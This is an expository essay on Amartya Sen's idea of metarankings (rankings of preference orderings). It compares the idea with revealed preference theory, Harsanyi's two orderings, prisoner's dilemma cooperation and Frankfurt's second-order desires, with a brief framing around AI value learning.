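# Amartya Sen's metarankings of preferences and meta-preferences in AI value learning

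## Why Sen thought one preference ordering was not enough

In the essays *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) and *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen proposed that people can rank their options and also rank the possible rankings of those options. This ranking of rankings, or metaranking, can describe someone who has one set of preferences but considers another set better. Researchers who want AI systems to learn what people value now discuss a similar idea, called meta-preferences, because a person's preferences often conflict and the person may have views about which of them should count.

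Sen first presented the idea at a conference on practical reason in Bristol in 1972. It grew out of his objection that economists usually described a person by a single ranking of options and relied on that ranking for far too much.

### Orderings and utility functions

Take a nurse with a free Saturday. She can work a paid extra shift, visit her brother, who is ill, or volunteer at a free clinic. Suppose she puts the visit first, the clinic second and the shift third. Her ranking is a preference ordering if it has two properties. It is complete if, for any two options, she ranks one above the other or holds them equal. It is transitive if her comparisons chain together: since she ranks the visit above the clinic and the clinic above the shift, she also ranks the visit above the shift. In symbols, where A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B in her eyes:

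- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: for all A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Real people often fall short of both. The nurse might be sure that the visit comes first but not know how the clinic compares with the shift, which would make her ordering incomplete. This often does no harm. As the entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who knows her favourite among five objects need not rank the other four. Other gaps may remain however long the person reflects, as in the entry's example of a choice between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. Failures of transitivity look worse. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A has no favourite, and a dealer could trade her the three stamps in a cycle indefinitely, charging ten cents for each swap.

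A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options ranked higher. The nurse's ordering could become 3 for the visit, 2 for the clinic and 1 for the shift, or equally 100, 7 and 0, because only the order of the numbers matters. Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean pleasure, but here it only represents a ranking. Much of Sen's argument concerns what happens when people confuse the two meanings.

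### Revealed preference

The obvious way for economists to find out a person's ordering is to watch what the person picks. The revealed preference approach goes further and defines preference as choice. Paul Samuelson, who proposed this in 1938, wanted to remove mental states from the theory altogether. If the nurse goes to the clinic when she could have worked the shift, by definition she prefers the clinic, and there is no further fact about her mind to discover.

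Sen objected to theorists' next step, which is to represent the ordering by a utility function and call the result the person's own utility. "With this set of definitions you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility," he wrote, except by being inconsistent, for instance by picking x over y and then promptly picking y over x. A single-minded egoist and a "raving altruist" both maximise their own utility in this sense, provided each is consistent. Sen called this definitional egoism. Under these definitions, no consistent behaviour could count against the claim that everyone pursues their own interests, though the claim sounds like a discovery about human beings.

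Sen agreed with Samuelson that consistency is a real requirement, and that observation could show people failing to meet it. But the test is hard to run. People like variety, so choosing different lunches on Monday and Tuesday is not inconsistent, and over longer periods it is difficult to tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. Even if a person passed, the test would not show how selfish they were.

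Most economists never followed Samuelson's proposal to the letter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and today they mainly use the approach to infer orderings from observed choices and to test whether those choices fit the axioms. This more modest use does not imply definitional egoism, but Sen's objection still applies wherever someone infers a person's welfare directly from their choices.

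### Four jobs for one ordering

Sen complained that the economic theory of choice has too little structure, whereas critics often complain that it has too much, since nobody carries a complete ranking of everything in their head. Economists assign a person one ordering, then use it to represent the person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done, and actual choices. Sen thought someone who had no use for the differences among these would be a bit of a fool. This explains his title and his line about the "rational fool decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering", which the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reproduces.

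The nurse's Saturday shows how the four can come apart. Let "interests" mean how she fares if one ignores her feelings for other people, and let "welfare" include those feelings. (Sen draws this line elsewhere in the essay, though not in the passage on the four jobs.)

| What the ordering represents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests | shift | visit | clinic |
| Her welfare | visit | shift | clinic |
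| Her view of what should be done | clinic | visit | shift |
| Her actual choices | visit | clinic | shift |

She needs the money, so the shift serves her interests best. Seeing her brother would ease her distress about his illness, so the visit does most for her welfare. She believes the clinic's patients have the strongest claim on her time. She chooses to visit her brother. If he were away, she would go to the clinic, although she expects to be worse off there than on the shift.

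An observer who sees only her choices learns the ordering in the last row of the table. That ordering is complete and transitive, and a utility function fits it. But if the observer treats that function as a measure of her welfare, he will wrongly conclude that the clinic does her more good than the shift. He will also miss her belief that she ought to have gone to the clinic.

### Sympathy and commitment

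The nurse has two different reasons for giving up the shift, which Sen called sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. Commitment, in his narrower definition, is choosing an act that one expects to be worse for one's own welfare than an available alternative. Sen's example is knowing that somebody is torturing other people. Your response is sympathy if the knowledge makes you sick, and commitment if you feel no worse yourself but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

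Acting on sympathy is therefore egoistic in one important sense. Another person's pleasure pleases you and their pain hurts you, so helping them also helps you. This does not divide people into the kind and the selfish. Mark Peacock, who has written several studies of Sen's essay, concludes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that altruism can belong with either sympathy or commitment, depending on how one defines it.

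Commitment is defined by the welfare a person expects, so someone who ends up worse off through a miscalculation has not shown commitment. Where outcomes are uncertain, the definition uses expected welfare (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). A harder case arises when the dutiful act is also the best one for the person. If the nurse would feel so guilty on the shift that the clinic is the better day for her overall, going to the clinic does not count as commitment under the narrow definition. Sen therefore offered a wider one, which also covers an act that maximises the person's expected welfare, as long as the person would still choose it in at least one situation where it did not. If she would go to the clinic even without the prospect of guilt, she acts from commitment. However, the wider definition depends on what people would do in circumstances that never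 arose, which Sen admitted is hard to establish even about oneself.

Sen illustrated the contrast with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second immediately takes the large one. The first boy is upset and calls this unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second then asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one.

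The second boy's reply works only if sympathy would have moved the first boy to take the small apple. In that case, the first boy would be just as content now, because the second boy's enjoyment of the large apple would make up for his own loss. He is angry, so sympathy probably would not have been his reason. Sen infers that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment, accepting a loss that he did not want someone else to impose on him.

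Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the story demonstrates commitment, as Peacock explains in a chapter on the example. In *Sen's Apples*, Peacock uses the story to illuminate one kind of commitment, which is following a social norm. There is room for doubt because the first boy never makes a choice. The only evidence is his annoyance and his claim about what he would have chosen, and a boy who wanted the large apple all along might have said the same thing and been just as annoyed. The norm reading has the advantage of explaining why he calls the outcome unfair and not merely disappointing, since the person who picks first is supposed to leave the better piece and the second boy did not. Whichever reading is right, a strict revealed preference theorist can say nothing about the first boy's preferences, because he made no choice.

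Economists can accommodate sympathy by treating it as an externality, an effect of one person's situation on another's welfare. Some standard results about markets then fail, but the basic model of choice still holds. Commitment is a more serious problem because that model assumes that whatever a person chooses is at least as good for her as any other available option. A person who acts from commitment knowingly chooses something worse for herself, so her choices no longer show which option is best for her, even if they are consistent.

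Sen thought this may be rare when people shop for themselves, limited to things like boycotts. He thought it mattered more in work, where no employer can supervise and reward every bit of effort, and in large elections, where many people vote although a single vote has almost no chance of changing the result. It also matters whenever one person relies on another's honest answer. Sen imagined a world without it, in which a stranger asks the way to the railway station, and the man he asks points to the post office and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope in case it contains something valuable.

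### Preference as an all-things-considered ranking

A defender of the single ordering can answer that Sen has taken "preference" too narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Hausman held in 2012 that preferences in economics are always total, meaning that they rank options after weighing everything the person cares about. On that reading, the nurse who goes to the clinic prefers, all things considered, to go. Her moral view is among the things she considered, so she has not chosen against her preferences, and one ordering describes her choices.

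This seems a reasonable proposal about how to use the word "preference", and Sen would have had little reason to resist it. He said he had no strong views on its correct use, so long as nobody used it for both "chosen" and "better for the person" in the same argument. The proposal also does not bring back revealed preference in Samuelson's sense, because Hausman holds that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a preference cannot simply be a choice.

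The defender has to give up inferring welfare from preference. If the nurse's total ranking includes her duties and loyalties, satisfying it need not make her better off. The encyclopedia entry, citing Sen, likewise concludes that it does not seem possible to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. So a narrower version of the complaint still holds. One ordering can summarise what a person will choose, but a second is needed for how well she fares and a third for what she thinks is right.

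The total ranking also doesn't show how the person arrived at it. Two nurses might both put the clinic above the shift, one because she enjoys the company there and the other because she thinks she must. They would probably react very differently if the company got worse. There may also be no neat rule for combining the separate considerations into a total. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for combining a person's rankings on separate aspects can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also produce a complete and transitive ranking.

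Good manners can prevent even a person's choices from forming an ordering. A polite dinner guest takes nothing when the only fruit left in the bowl is an apple. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. No fixed ranking of apple, orange and nothing produces this pattern, because adding an orange she did not want reversed her choice between the apple and nothing. The usual fix is to treat "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options. This works, but it requires knowing about the manners, which cannot be learned from the choices alone.

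### Harsanyi's two orderings

Two orderings might be enough, and the economist John Harsanyi had already proposed two in 1955. A person's "ethical" preferences are what the person would prefer on impersonal social grounds alone. To identify them, Harsanyi asks which social situation you would choose if you did not know your place in it and had an equal chance of occupying every position. A person's "subjective" preferences are the person's actual preferences, whether they rest on personal interest or on anything else.

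Sen regarded Harsanyi's two orderings as an advance because they separate what a person thinks good for society from what the person thinks good from their own point of view. Sympathy clearly belongs in the subjective ordering, but it is unclear whether commitment does. Harsanyi used subjective preferences to define a person's utility function, which suggests that they reflect welfare and exclude commitment, but he also described them as the person's preferences in the full sense, which suggests that they include it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* identifies a further gap in the scheme, which gives a person no basis for choosing when the two orderings rank different acts first.

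Sen had two reasons for wanting more. The first concerns loyalty to a particular group. Suppose the nurse gives up her Saturday to stand on a picket line with colleagues from her old hospital. She expects to be worse off for it, so the act does not reflect her own welfare. She is not being impartial either, because she goes out of loyalty to her colleagues and would not do the same for strangers with an equally good case. *Rational Fools* opens with Francis Edgeworth, a Victorian economist who wrote as though a person must be either an egoist or a utilitarian. Sen thought this left out the claims of families, friends, neighbourhoods and classes, which lie between the claims of oneself and those of everybody. A good deal of commitment is to groups like these.

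His second reason holds even for someone who cares only about morality. Harsanyi's scheme picks out one ordering as the ethical one but does not rank the others, although one ordering can be more ethical than a second and less ethical than a third. The nurse might think it best to live by the ordering that puts the clinic first. She might also think that the ordering she actually follows, with the clinic ahead of the shift, is morally better than the one based on her welfare, and that the welfare ordering is better than one based on her interests with no feeling for her brother. To express those judgements, she has to rank the orderings themselves.

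## How a metaranking works

Let X be a set of alternatives, which for Sen are mutually exclusive combinations of actions. Let Y be the set of all possible orderings of X. A metaranking is an ordering of Y by some standard, such as morality.

The number of orderings in Y grows quickly as options are added. Three options have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict orderings (orderings without ties), four have 24, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Nobody could rank millions of orderings, but Sen did not require a metaranking to be complete. He expected that moral metarankings would often leave some orderings uncompared, and thought they would still usually express more than Harsanyi's pair of ethical and subjective preferences.

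### Four orderings of the same options

In a concrete version of Sen's abstract example from *Rational Fools*, the nurse receives an unexpected $300. She can keep it (k), give it to a friend who may return the favour (f), or give it anonymously to strangers in need (s).

| Sen's label | What the ordering represents | Best to worst | Swaps needed to reach M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | The most moral ordering | s, f, k | 0 |
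| C | Her actual choices | f, s, k | 1 |
| A | Her welfare, including sympathy | f, k, s | 2 |
| B | Her interests, without sympathy | k, f, s | 3 |

If she ignores her feelings for others, keeping the money is best for her, and giving it to a friend who may repay her is better than giving it to strangers who cannot. Sympathy moves f to the top of her welfare ordering, because she takes pleasure in helping the friend. Her choices also show what Sen calls commitment, since she would give the money to the strangers if the friend were out of reach, even though she would be better off keeping it. She thinks the strangers should come first because they need the money most.

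Sen imagined a morality that ranks these orderings M, C, A, B, as the nurse might rank her orderings for the free Saturday. He thought the order below M mattered because people's behaviour is often a compromise between morality and their other aims. Even if the nurse won't live by M, she can still ask whether moving from C to A would make things worse.

The last column of the table counts the swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn an ordering into M. Here the count matches the metaranking, but Sen did not require that. Someone who thinks favouritism is a serious wrong might rank B above A, on the grounds that keeping one's own money is less objectionable than spending it on one's friends. Two orderings can also have the same count. For example, C and the ordering s, k, f are both one swap from M. If the nurse has no view on whether it is worse to put a friend before strangers or to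 put herself before a friend, her metaranking is incomplete.

A metaranking can use a standard other than morality. Sen suggested that it could describe an ideology, a set of political priorities or the interests of a class, and that people could use it to express a wish for different tastes.

### What choices can reveal

An observer who watches the nurse long enough can learn C. The nurse gives to the friend when she can, to strangers when the friend is away, and keeps the money only if she can do neither. But M, A and B could each still be any of the six orderings, which leaves 216 combinations. Sen concluded that choices reveal C at most, and sometimes not even that, since a person's choices may not form an ordering. To learn the rest, people have to examine their own minds and tell each other what they find.

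Sen thought that questions could also reveal how much better one option is than another, which an ordering leaves out. Suppose you have told him that x is best for your welfare, then y, then z. He then asks which other orderings are most like yours, as a police officer making a photofit picture asks a witness which face looks more like the suspect's.

Suppose your welfare would be 10 with x, 9 with y and 1 with z, so your ordering is x, y, z. The orderings y, x, z and x, z, y are each one swap away from yours. You would probably call y, x, z the closer one, because it reverses a welfare difference of only 1, while x, z, y reverses a difference of 8. Sen can infer from your answer that the gap between x and y is smaller than the gap between y and z.

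Your ranking of the six orderings does not tell him that the gaps are 1 and 8. If closeness depends on the total of all the differences an ordering reverses, you would rank the orderings the same way if your welfare levels were 10, 6 and 1. Sen's solution was to go up another level, to rankings of rankings of rankings, and so on. He said that this could determine a person's welfare function as precisely as one liked, provided the answers were consistent. The result came out of discussions with Ken Binmore in 1975, but by 1977 they had not written the joint paper they planned. Sen wanted to show how much economists can do once they stop treating choices as their only evidence. He did not recommend the method as the best way to find out about someone's welfare.

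In *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (2011), the economist Sebastian Silva-Leander tried to infer more from choices alone. The paper gives each person two orderings of the options, one reflecting self-centred motives, including sympathy, and the other reflecting reasons that everyone in a group shares. If a person picks x and rejects y, an observer cannot tell which motive was responsible, and can infer only that neither motive favoured y and that at least one favoured x.

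A group's choices provide more evidence than one person's. Silva-Leander assumes that people's self-centred motives are independent of one another, so the probabilities multiply. If there is a 70% chance that self-interest favours x for any one person who chooses it, the chance that it does so for all ten members of a group who choose x is below 3%. The more people agree, the more likely it is that they share a reason. The independence assumption is weak, however, because people who agree often have the same interests. For example, ten nurses could all vote for higher pay out of self-interest, without a moral reason.

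Silva-Leander's model also cannot represent the kind of case that led Sen to metarankings, in which a person acts against their own welfare out of commitment. Silva-Leander assumes that a person whose two motives conflict will choose both options, so nobody in the model acts this way. If the nurse gives the money to strangers, the model implies that she would not have been better off keeping it, but she would have been. Sen's metaranking ranks orderings of options, whereas the shared ordering that Silva-Leander calls a meta-preference ranks the options themselves, so his method cannot show what a person thinks of their own preferences.

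### The prisoner's dilemma

Sen first applied metarankings in 1974, to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they needed to be. Schmidt and van der Veen (1976), in *Rationaliteit en moraal*, illustrate the dilemma with two village shops that can open for either 40 or 55 hours a week. Each gets half the market if they keep the same hours, but if one opens for longer, it gets 60%. Each shopkeeper cares most about market share and, when the share is the same, prefers the shorter week.

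Each shopkeeper does better by opening for 55 hours, whatever the other does. So both open for 55 hours, and each gets half the market, which they could also have had if both had opened for 40 hours.

Sen compared these preferences with two others that he considered more moral. The table scores the four outcomes for one shopkeeper, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Her rival's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

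| Preferences | Rival opens 40, she opens 40 | Rival opens 40, she opens 55 | Rival opens 55, she opens 40 | Rival opens 55, she opens 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Assurance | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Other-regarding | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A shopkeeper with assurance preferences wants to open for 40 hours if her rival does and for 55 if he does not. Two such shopkeepers will both choose 40 as long as each is confident that the other will. A shopkeeper with other-regarding preferences chooses 40 whatever her rival does. Sen's metaranking put the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the prisoner's dilemma ordering last.

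If both shopkeepers keep their prisoner's dilemma preferences but act as if they had other-regarding ones, both open for 40 hours. By their real preferences (the first row), each then scores 3, instead of the 2 they would get by acting on those preferences directly. Sen thought this gave people a reason to encourage one another to have the more moral preferences, or at least to act as if they did. He saw the same problem on a farm commune that shares its income according to need, where each member gains almost nothing from working harder, whatever the others do.

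In *Rational Fools*, Sen used metarankings to explain why people in laboratory experiments often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The game theorists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had suggested that average players were not sophisticated enough to see that defecting was the only rational strategy. Sen replied that they might be more sophisticated than the theory allowed. A player might ask what preferences she would like the other player to have, and then consider having those preferences herself or acting as if she did. Counting who cooperates cannot show which explanation is right, because a confused player and a reflective one make the same choice.

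Peacock points out in *Conclusion* that Sen described acting on an as-if ranking in much the same terms he later used for violations of "self-goal choice", the assumption that people always choose in pursuit of their own goals.

### Would people act on the better ordering?

The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, commenting on Sen's paper, denied that defecting is the self-interested choice. He thought the problem had no determinate solution, because each player tries to work out what the other will do, knowing that the other is doing the same, and the reasoning never ends. In his reply, Sen maintained that individual rationality conflicts with what is best for everyone in such games. Sen's position seems stronger, because the shopkeeper gains from opening for 55 hours either way and so does not need to predict what her rival will do.

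Watkins proposed another moral ordering, which he called the Moralist's. It ranks both shops opening for 40 hours first and both opening for 55 hours second, so it favours equal treatment. But two Moralists may still end up working 55 hours, because each would rather match a rival who opens for longer than lose customers to him. Schmidt and van der Veen examined all six orderings that put mutual cooperation first and found that four reliably produce it. The other two are the assurance and Moralist orderings, under which a cautious player who wants to avoid the worst outcome will defect.

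Schmidt and van der Veen argue that Sen put the other-regarding ordering on top because it works well, and that how well it works also depends on whether people can learn to follow it. The assurance ordering is one swap away from the prisoner's dilemma ordering, while the other-regarding ordering is three swaps away. They suggest that people would find the smaller change easier to adopt, though they admit this is hard to check. If so, a metaranking with assurance on top might produce more cooperation in practice, even though it guarantees less.

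They also doubt that any metaranking can remove the dilemma, because Sen's players keep their real interests and remain free to act on them. Even a conscientious shopkeeper who knows that her rival had the same moral education cannot be certain that he will act on it, and she knows that he has the same doubt about her. If she follows the moral ordering only because everyone gains when everyone follows it, her doubts about her rival weaken her reason to do so. Her reason would not depend on him if she really thought the ordering was better, but Sen did not explain how a society could reliably get people to think that.

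The philosopher Kurt Baier argued in *Rationality and morality* (1977) that Sen's account of morality leaves the individual's good in conflict with the good of all, and adds a second conflict between acting rationally and doing what is best for oneself. For example, a shopkeeper who acts rationally on other-regarding preferences opens for 40 hours even if her rival opens for 55, the worst outcome for her according to her real preferences.

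She could try to protect herself by acting on the moral ordering only with people who do the same. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that this fails too. Once her rival has committed himself to 40 hours, her real preferences favour dropping the moral ordering and opening for 55. If something prevented that, she would be cooperating only because she was forced to.

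According to Macintosh, Sen expressed similar worries both in his reply to the comments on the 1974 paper and in *Rationality and morality* (1977), his answer to Baier's article of the same name. Macintosh suggests that Sen may have wanted people to change one another's preferences together and cooperate only after they had succeeded. Read this way, the argument is sound, but it shows only that two people with prisoner's dilemma preferences would both gain if both followed a better ordering. It does not give either of them a self-interested reason to follow it alone.

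### Value systems and richer options

Mario Bunge, a philosopher and physicist, accepted the formal definition of a metaranking but denied that it defined a morality. His two-page note, *Morality as Meta-Ranking*, objected that a ranking of rankings of actions is a value system, whereas a morality ranks rules of social behaviour. A rule such as "keep your promises" applies to many situations, while a metaranking ranks the orderings of one set of options. For example, the nurse's judgements about the $300 do not settle what she should do on her next free Saturday. Sen could reply that a person may use rules to decide which orderings are better, but then the moral judgement comes from the rules and the metaranking records the result.

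Another objection is that metarankings are unnecessary, because one ordering over more detailed options could replace them. Macintosh comes close to this objection when he says that a person who keeps both prisoner's dilemma and moral preferences is "conflicted, not moral", because she prefers to exploit her rival under one ordering and to cooperate under the other. He thinks she must replace the old preferences with new ones. In the nurse's case, pairing each use of the money with each ordering she might act on gives 3 × 6 = 18 options, such as "give to strangers, acting on M". A single ordering of all 18 could include her views about the orderings as well as the actions.

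This is possible in principle but helps little, because her welfare, her moral view and her choices can still rank the 18 options differently, so one ordering would again not be enough. The observer would also still have to ask her which ordering she acted on, since he cannot see this when the money goes to strangers. Silva-Leander objects to using "preference" for everything a person seeks for any reason, because the word would then merely describe behaviour and lose its normative content. The same distinction answers Macintosh. The shopkeeper's two orderings contradict each other only if both represent what she prefers all things considered, and in Sen's account one represents her interests and the other guides her action.

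Sen said that a structure is not a theory, and that people could use this one to build competing theories. The metaranking M, C, A, B records the nurse's judgement that it would be better to put strangers before her friend. It does not show why she thinks so, or whether she wants to become someone who puts strangers first.

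## Second-order desires and metarankings compared

People can judge a preference ordering better than their own without wanting to have it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt was interested in which desires people want to have. His essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* came out in January 1971, the year before Sen presented metarankings in Bristol. In it, he argues that people differ from other creatures because they care which of their desires they act on, rather than, as is often said, because they can reason.

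### Frankfurt's addicts

A smoker who wishes she did not want a cigarette does not seem entirely free, even though nothing stops her from lighting it. Lecture notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College begin with this difficulty for a common view, that people act freely when nothing stops them from doing what they want.

For Frankfurt, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. People often have conflicting first-order desires, and he defines a person's will as the one that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire.

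A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire. He would have a second-order volition only if he wanted the craving to be his will, so that it moved him to take the drug. Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions was essential to being a person, and he called a creature that has desires but no such volitions a wanton. In his view, animals, young children and some adults are wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

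Harry Frankfurt illustrates second-order desires with three addicts who all crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off the drug, and wants to act on that desire instead. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but does not care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted.

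For Frankfurt, people have free will when they can bring their will into line with their second-order volitions. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes this as the freedom to want what one wants to want. The unwilling addict lacks it because he cannot make himself act on his desire to abstain. The willing addict lacks it too, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought of the craving. But Frankfurt holds the willing addict responsible for taking the drug, since he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

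### One smoker in three forms

In Frankfurt's terms, the smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire not to have that desire. If she also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to be the one she acts on, she has a second-order volition and is an unwilling addict.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, put Frankfurt's idea into the language of preference in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). Write S for smoking, A for abstaining and ≻ for "is preferred to". The smoker then has two attitudes:

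- S ≻ A: she prefers smoking to abstaining.
- (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A): she would rather prefer abstaining than prefer smoking.

The second line makes sense only if people can have preferences about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists usually take people to rank bundles of goods, while most philosophers take them to rank propositions. Jeffrey sided with the philosophers, arguing in *Frameworks for preference* (1974) that people rank ways the world might be, and that a person's acts belong in the ranking because the person is part of the world. A person's preferences are part of the world too, so they can go into the same ranking.

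A smoker can rationally prefer smoking and also wish she did not have that preference, because both attitudes can come from one consistent ranking. Suppose an evening is worth 3 to her if she has no craving and does not smoke, 2 if she has a craving and smokes, and 1 if she has a craving and goes without. When she has the craving, smoking is better than abstaining, by 2 to 1, but she would still rather not have the craving, by 3 to 2.

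Sen gave a wish to enjoy smoking less as an example of what a metaranking can express. The difference from Jeffrey's version becomes clear if the smoker has a third option, nicotine gum (G), besides smoking (S) and abstaining (A). Her present ordering is S, G, A, but she would most like to have A, G, S. Failing that, she would like to have G, A, S, because she would then abstain whenever she ran out of gum. She would like G, S, A less, because she would then smoke when the gum ran out, but she would still prefer it to her present ordering. Her metaranking puts these four orderings in the sequence A-G-S, G-A-S, G-S-A, S-G-A, and it can leave the other two unranked.

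| | Frankfurt | Jeffrey | Sen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the smoker evaluates | Her desire for a cigarette | Her preference for smoking over abstaining | Her whole ordering of the options |
| How she evaluates it | She wants not to have it, or not to act on it | She ranks it below the opposite preference | She ranks it against other possible orderings |
| Standard | Which desire she identifies with | Her own preferences | Any standard, including a morality |
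| Purpose | To explain free will and what makes someone a person | To represent an unwilling addict within decision theory | To express moral judgements that one ordering cannot |

Jeffrey's framework could also express the smoker's metaranking, because "my ordering is A, G, S" describes a way the world might be. It could also include comparisons that a metaranking leaves out, such as whether she would rather lose the craving or get a pay rise. But Jeffrey's ranking reflects only the smoker's own preferences, while Sen's metaranking can use a standard she does not share, such as her church's view of which tastes are best.

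In *Rational Fools*, Sen's note on metarankings cites Jeffrey's paper and work by Ken Binmore and Burton Weisbrod. Sen does not cite Frankfurt there or in his notes to the passages that follow, on weakness of will, liberty and the prisoner's dilemma. Jeffrey's paper came out in July 1974, two years after the Bristol conference, so Sen cannot have got the idea from the published version. Frankfurt's essay appeared early enough for Sen to have read it, but these notes contain no evidence that he had. They support only an indirect connection, through Sen's citation of Jeffrey, who was building on Frankfurt.

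### Judging an ordering better and wishing to have it

The nurse who receives $300 thinks the most moral ordering puts strangers before her friend. She may not want to have that ordering herself, perhaps because she fears it would make her a colder friend. The smoker, by contrast, wishes for different tastes but may see nothing immoral in smoking.

A metaranking can represent both attitudes, but only the smoker's is close to Frankfurt's second-order desires. Sen's example of a heroin user is even closer, because the man would have preferred not to have his present tastes, although given those tastes he is better off with the drug. The nurse's judgement need not involve any desire about her own desires, and she could make the same judgement about someone else's orderings.

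Frankfurt's doctor wants to have a craving without acting on it. Sen describes the reverse case, in which a person acts as if she had a better ordering than her own, as the shopkeeper does when she opens for 40 hours. Frankfurt would say that some desire of her own must still move her, such as a desire to do her part. Sen's description does not identify that desire, so it shows less about her motives than Frankfurt's would.

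### Watson's objection

Frankfurt wanted second-order volitions to explain why the unwilling addict's desire to abstain is more truly his own than the craving. The philosopher Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that they cannot. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. According to Frankfurt, a person whose desires conflict identifies with one of them by having a higher-order volition in its favour.
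2. A higher-order volition is itself a desire.
3. People need not care which of their higher-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict does not care whether he takes the drug. So a desire does not gain authority merely by being about another desire.
4. A third-order volition could favour one second-order desire over another, but the third premise applies to it too, and to every order above it.
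5. Therefore, the order of a desire cannot explain why it is the person's own.

The smoker might well have conflicting second-order desires. She wants not to want cigarettes, but she also likes being one of the smokers who chat outside her office, and she would be sorry to lose the craving that takes her there. Watson writes that to add second-order desires to the conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders".

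A second-order desire can even deserve less authority than the desire it opposes. Watson describes someone brought up to think divorce always wrong, who no longer sees any reason to stay married but still feels averse to divorce. The aversion sounds like a moral judgement and produces guilt, but it comes only from the person's upbringing. Second-order desires can have the same origin. Someone brought up to be ashamed of sex might wish not to desire it, although on reflection he thinks there is nothing wrong with it. He seems to be an answer to a question in the Pomona notes, whether a person could ever be freer by acting on the first-order desire.

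### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 essay, where he admitted that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevent someone from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought a person could stop without being arbitrary by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire. This commitment would "resound" through all the higher orders and leave no further question to ask.

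Watson called the reply lame if it means only that the person refuses to form desires of a still higher order, because that refusal is arbitrary. If the decisive commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson thought they usually do this, asking what is most worth doing before they ask which of their desires they want to act on.

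Frankfurt developed his answer in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared making a decisive commitment with checking a sum. Someone who is confident that further checks would give the same result can reasonably stop, although more checks are always possible. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he added that a person is wholehearted if she is satisfied with the state of her own mind and has no interest in changing it. This does not require another desire or decision.

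This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. A smoker who has thought about her wish to stop wanting cigarettes, and has no doubts left, does not need a third-order desire to back it up. But if the wish gets its authority from the absence of doubt, then its order no longer explains that authority. She could be just as free of doubt about a plan to give up cigarettes without having thought about her desires at all. The answer also leaves open why wholehearted commitments should have authority, since a person may have no doubts either because she has considered the objections or because she has never heard any.

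### How far the objection reaches Sen

Watson's objection does not affect a moral metaranking in the same way. The nurse ranks the ordering that puts strangers first above the one she acts on because the strangers need the money most. Any authority her judgement has comes from that reason, not from its being about orderings. If someone asks why need should matter, she has to give a moral argument, and a ranking one level higher would not help. Sen himself uses higher levels to measure welfare, which does not require them to have any authority.

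The objection does apply when a metaranking expresses a wish for different tastes. The smoker's wish to have the ranking A, G, S is one more preference, and it may conflict with her wish to keep enjoying the company of other smokers. People can also have several metarankings, based on different standards. Sen's framework does not determine which should guide a person, or whether any should override what the person actually chooses.

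Watson's own theory raises the separate question of whether a second level is needed at all. He distinguishes what people value from what they merely desire. For example, a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby sees no good at all in doing it. For Watson, people's values are the principles and aims they would defend in a calm and honest moment as making for a good life. They use these values to rank their options, and they act unfreely when something else moves them against that ranking.

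In the nurse's case, this gives two orderings of the same options, one for what she thinks most worth doing and one for what she does. Describing the conflict between them does not require a ranking of rankings. But the two orderings do not show how she would judge other orderings, and Sen's second level is useful for recording that, even if Watson is right that it has no special authority.

### Berlin's tyrant

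Sen thought that metarankings could also help with a problem about liberty, and he quoted Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin pointed out that if freedom means being able to do what you want, you can become free by wanting less. A tyrant could then "free" his subjects by conditioning them to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he had planned for them.

A tyrant might close the border and condition people until they no longer want to travel. Their choices would then suggest that they are content. But if they still wish they wanted to travel, or think their old preference ordering was better, their metaranking places the old ordering above the new one. An observer who asked them about their metaranking would learn that they had lost something.

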